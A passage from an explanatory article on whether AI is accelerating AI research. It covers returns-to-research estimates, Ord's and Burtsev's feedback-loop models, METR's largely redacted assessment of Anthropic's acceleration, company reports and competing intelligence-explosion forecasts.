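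Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared efficiency gains with research effort in several kinds of software and got about 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden at Forethought used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top.

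The value of r also affects the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by a fraction u, progress accelerates without extra people or chips when

r × 6.5 × u > 1

If r is 1, u has to exceed 15% for the loop to sustain itself, well above the estimated 9%. The threshold falls to 11% if r is 1.4 and to 7% if r is 2.1, so 9% would be enough in the last case. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the value of r, which nobody has measured well.

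Returns could also be high for a while and then fall. AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause temporary "growth spurts". By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI cannot improve then limit the overall gain. Other parts have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that.

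### Ord's correction

The 29-month result assumes that improvements feed back instantly. But a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the system can help find the next improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can run to infinity.

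If a cycle always takes at least a month, a company can complete at most 12 in a year. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so the year's total is finite too, however large it is. Growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before it, which requires the time per cycle to shrink towards zero.

For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the length of each cycle also has to shrink fast enough. If cycles take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, each half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 12 months, so even a small fixed improvement per cycle would produce infinite growth by then. If the nth cycle instead takes 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the cycles still shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Growth would then remain finite at any given time, even with enormous improvements in each cycle.

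In the example with r at 1.5, the twentieth doubling would take about two days and the fortieth about half an hour. No company could train and test a new model that fast. If each cycle brings one doubling and takes at least a month, the example stops being realistic after eight doublings, about two years in. Software would then double every month, which is still a 4,096-fold gain per year.

Ord thinks progress could plausibly start out exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI shortens the improvement cycle. Once the cycle cannot get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as the systems approach some limit. That limit might be far below the best possible intelligence, for example if the systems lack training data for certain skills or if neural networks are not the best design.

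Some cycles already take only seconds or minutes, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, which few researchers expected, but not dangerously fast growth. If AI made research only ten times as fast, a company would make a decade of progress each year.

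### Gain, difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition that also covers companies where people still do much of the research. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 when each infected person infects more than one other on average:

R = χa / σ

Here a is the gain, the proportional rise in research productivity from a small step in capability, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and gets into the next system. The difficulty term, σ, is the proportional fall in productivity because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

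Suppose an improvement in capability could make research 3% more productive, but the company loses half of that gain because it cannot check all the results. Meanwhile, harder problems lower productivity by 2%. R is then 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the effect of the improvement shrinks with each cycle. If the company kept 80% of the gain, R would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

The simple growth model is a special case. If capability is the logarithm of S, then a and χ are both 1 and σ is 1/r, so R equals r. But if 40% of the gain never reached the next system, an r of 1.5 would give an R of only 0.9. Poor evaluation could therefore make the loop fade even when returns to research are high.

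An improvement takes time to help with further research, and this delay limits how fast its effect can grow. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect grows by at most a factor of 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year. Extra researchers or chips can raise this limit only if they shorten the delay or increase R.

Burtsev simulated several cases. In the baseline, which had no feedback, human-level AI arrived after 24 years. In one case with feedback, R stayed below 1 throughout, but human-level AI arrived 2.7 years earlier than in the baseline. In another, R rose slightly above 1 and soon fell back below it, and human-level AI arrived after 13 years. Burtsev chose the gain and difficulty values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the simulations show that feedback can bring human-level AI much sooner without causing an explosion.

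Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own research, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither company's loop would grow on its own, but together their R is 1.1. Measuring R within one company could therefore miss a growing loop across the industry.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of a company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

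METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's progress on this score since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company's earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that newer internal models raised it.

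The result depends on how METR did the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR settled on about 2 but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

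METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

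Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything nonpublic, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to estimate r or R. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

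The index also measures performance on well-specified tasks, the kind AI already does best. Its scale is partly a matter of choice, so a doubled rate of progress on one index might be a larger or smaller change on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

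If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Suppose each normally provides half of the progress and the growth of training compute stays the same. To double the total, software has to improve three times as fast:

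0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of software progress requires labour to become nine times as productive, because √9 = 3. Cotra puts the required gain at four to nine times. The company also uses up easy ideas faster, so the productivity gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the current gain at tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff report informally.

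That agreement is weaker support than it looks. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them. Kwa also estimated a gain of only about 2.5 from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026. In Cotra's model, that gain would make software progress 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast, at the bottom of METR's range. The AI models improved between spring and autumn, which could explain part of the gap, but a fourfold difference suggests that at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

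### What the companies report

Anthropic's estimates have risen quickly. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August 2026 the company said in a public report that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the figure just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

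METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, the same week as METR's review, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

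Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

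However, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors. The two statements are compatible if AI's help has mostly made up for the growing difficulty of research. AI could then be essential to the company's progress without making it faster than before. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later work in mind, but he gave no figure that would settle the question.

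OpenAI's published figures, such as the hundredfold rise in coding agents' share of its research compute, show how much AI its researchers use but not how much faster they make progress.

### Why a faster pace is not enough

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. Every leading company is increasing those inputs, so its measured pace of progress does not show what would happen if those inputs stayed fixed.

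A year of fast progress could come from a feedback loop that is dying out. Suppose r is 0.7, the doubling time is six months, and a new AI tool makes all research twice as fast with no change in staff or chips. The next four doublings would take about 3, 4, 5.4 and 7.3 months. For a year the company would improve faster than before, much as METR found at Anthropic, but the fourth doubling would take longer than the original six months.

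A new method can also speed up AI progress without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures since 2023. In the best-performing description of the data, models trained to reason at length jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed this training method, so at least part of the acceleration did not require AI to do research.

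Money creates a slower feedback loop, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, since its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's only three- to fourfold. An average of AI progress can speed up in the same way when a faster-improving company or type of model becomes more important.

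Slow progress does not prove that the loop is weak. In Burtsev's model, a loop with R just above 1 can at first look like ordinary growth, and more staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will keep accelerating, because returns can change later. For example, growth of 10%, 20% and then 30% a month would be faster than exponential but would not have to lead to infinite growth.

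Following several cycles of development would provide better evidence. A company could estimate how much each new model raised research productivity, how much of that gain reached the next model and how much harder further progress became. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, their spending on each research input and the share of technical advances that AI produces. METR saw some information of this kind at Anthropic, but the company redacted it.

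### Forecasts

METR's findings surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. He expects Claude to lead most of it by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so his forecast may be too optimistic.

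On November 13, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel forecast that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because of its progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, he published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could happen in 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate sharply after that. Current models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, but he expects automated researchers to remove this weakness fairly quickly. He sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

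Erdil's estimate is about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He accepts that a feedback loop could exist but sees too little evidence that it would continue for long on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. The explosion Kokotajlo expects would require software to improve by many factors of ten before returns fell too low. For instance, if r started at 1.5 but dropped below 1 after three doublings, the accelerating phase would bring only an eightfold gain.

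Erdil's forecast is still much earlier than the one he gave in a previous interview with Patel, where he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. That is not quite the same milestone as full automation, but the change is large for someone who remains sceptical of a rapid explosion.

Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that even a 20% chance is high enough for governments to need a serious plan. Their expectations for 2027 are specific enough to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
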